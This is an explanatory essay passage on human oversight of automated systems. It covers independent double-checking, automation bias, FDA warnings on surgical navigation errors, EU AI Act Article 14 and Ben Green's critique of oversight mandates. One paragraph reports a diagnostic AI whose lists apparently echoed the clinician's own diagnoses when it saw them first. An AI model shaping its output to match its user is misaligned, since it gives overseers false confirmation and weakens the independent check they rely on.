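A second checker improves detection only by catching errors the first one misses. Suppose each of two people catches 60% of bad registrations. If their misses are independent, together they will catch 84%. If the second person always agrees with the first, the pair will still catch only 60%.

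Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, partly because they look at the same evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 bad registrations leave no trace on the screen, and each person catches 60 of the other 80. Two people working independently would catch 75. Adding more people can't raise the total above 80, but touching a landmark might.

People may also check less carefully because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. If sharing the job lowers each person's catch rate from 60% to 35% of errors, the pair will catch only 58%, slightly fewer than one careful person working alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second checker doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

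The second person should therefore decide before hearing the first person's answer, preferably from different evidence. When the captain of the Royal Majesty asked his second officer about a buoy, the officer based his answer on the GPS, so it wasn't an independent check. In an operating theatre, the surgeon could place the pointer and name the landmark without looking at the screen, while an assistant who can't see the wound reads out what the crosshairs show. Neither could then adjust their answer to fit the other's.

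An AI can lose its independence in the same way. Everett and colleagues' system was supposed to analyse each case separately from the clinician. Its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of the 29 cases where the AI went first, and in 48% of the 29 where the clinician went first. The clinician's answers had apparently influenced the AI's. A clinician who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would partly have been relying on their own diagnoses repeated back to them. Designers can avoid this by having the program record its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

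### What regulators require

In June 2017, the FDA sent a safety communication, *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems*, to ear, nose and throat surgeons, neurosurgeons, orthopaedic surgeons and oral surgeons. It warned that some navigation errors during operations had led to deaths, serious injuries, or procedures that surgeons had to prolong or abandon. According to the Legal Examiner (2017), this was the agency's second warning about such errors in just over a month.

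The FDA believed that many factors contributed to the errors and that no particular system was riskier than the others. Avoiding one brand therefore wouldn't protect patients, so surgeons had to check whichever system they used.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". For some uses of AI that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They must do so separately, which is important for the reasons above.

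The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, from the law firm Cooley, explains that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary from the law firm Cuatrecasas. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices in the later group. A navigation system that only fits touched markers to a scan may not count as AI, even though its errors can do just as much harm.

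### The case against relying on oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
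3. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.
4. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review that case.

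Much of the evidence from surgery and medicine fits Green's second step, but it doesn't show that the step holds in every case. Volunteers in a mock operating room missed many bad alignments, while a practised radiation oncologist with a fixed procedure caught nearly all of the errors he was looking for. Green's argument is strongest when a rule names a responsible person without giving them time, training or independent evidence. A surgeon who must "verify accuracy" but has no landmark near the target is in roughly that position.

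The third step is harder to establish, since it requires that somebody approved a flawed system only because oversight was promised. That is plausible for a controversial police algorithm, but surgical navigation would probably be widely used even without that promise, because surgeons find it helpful.

There are also good reasons to keep the duties. Some errors, such as using another patient's scan, are easy for people to catch and disastrous if nobody does. A surgeon with a clear duty to check can more easily justify stopping an operation for five minutes while colleagues wait. Removing the duties would also leave patients with the same flawed system and one fewer chance of catching its mistakes.

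A rule could meet much of Green's objection by requiring test results. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers remain aware of over-reliance, and a manufacturer might try to satisfy that with a paragraph in the manual. A stricter rule could require the manufacturer to test typical surgeons on a mix of good and shifted registrations, then publish how many shifted ones the surgeons caught and how many good ones they rejected.
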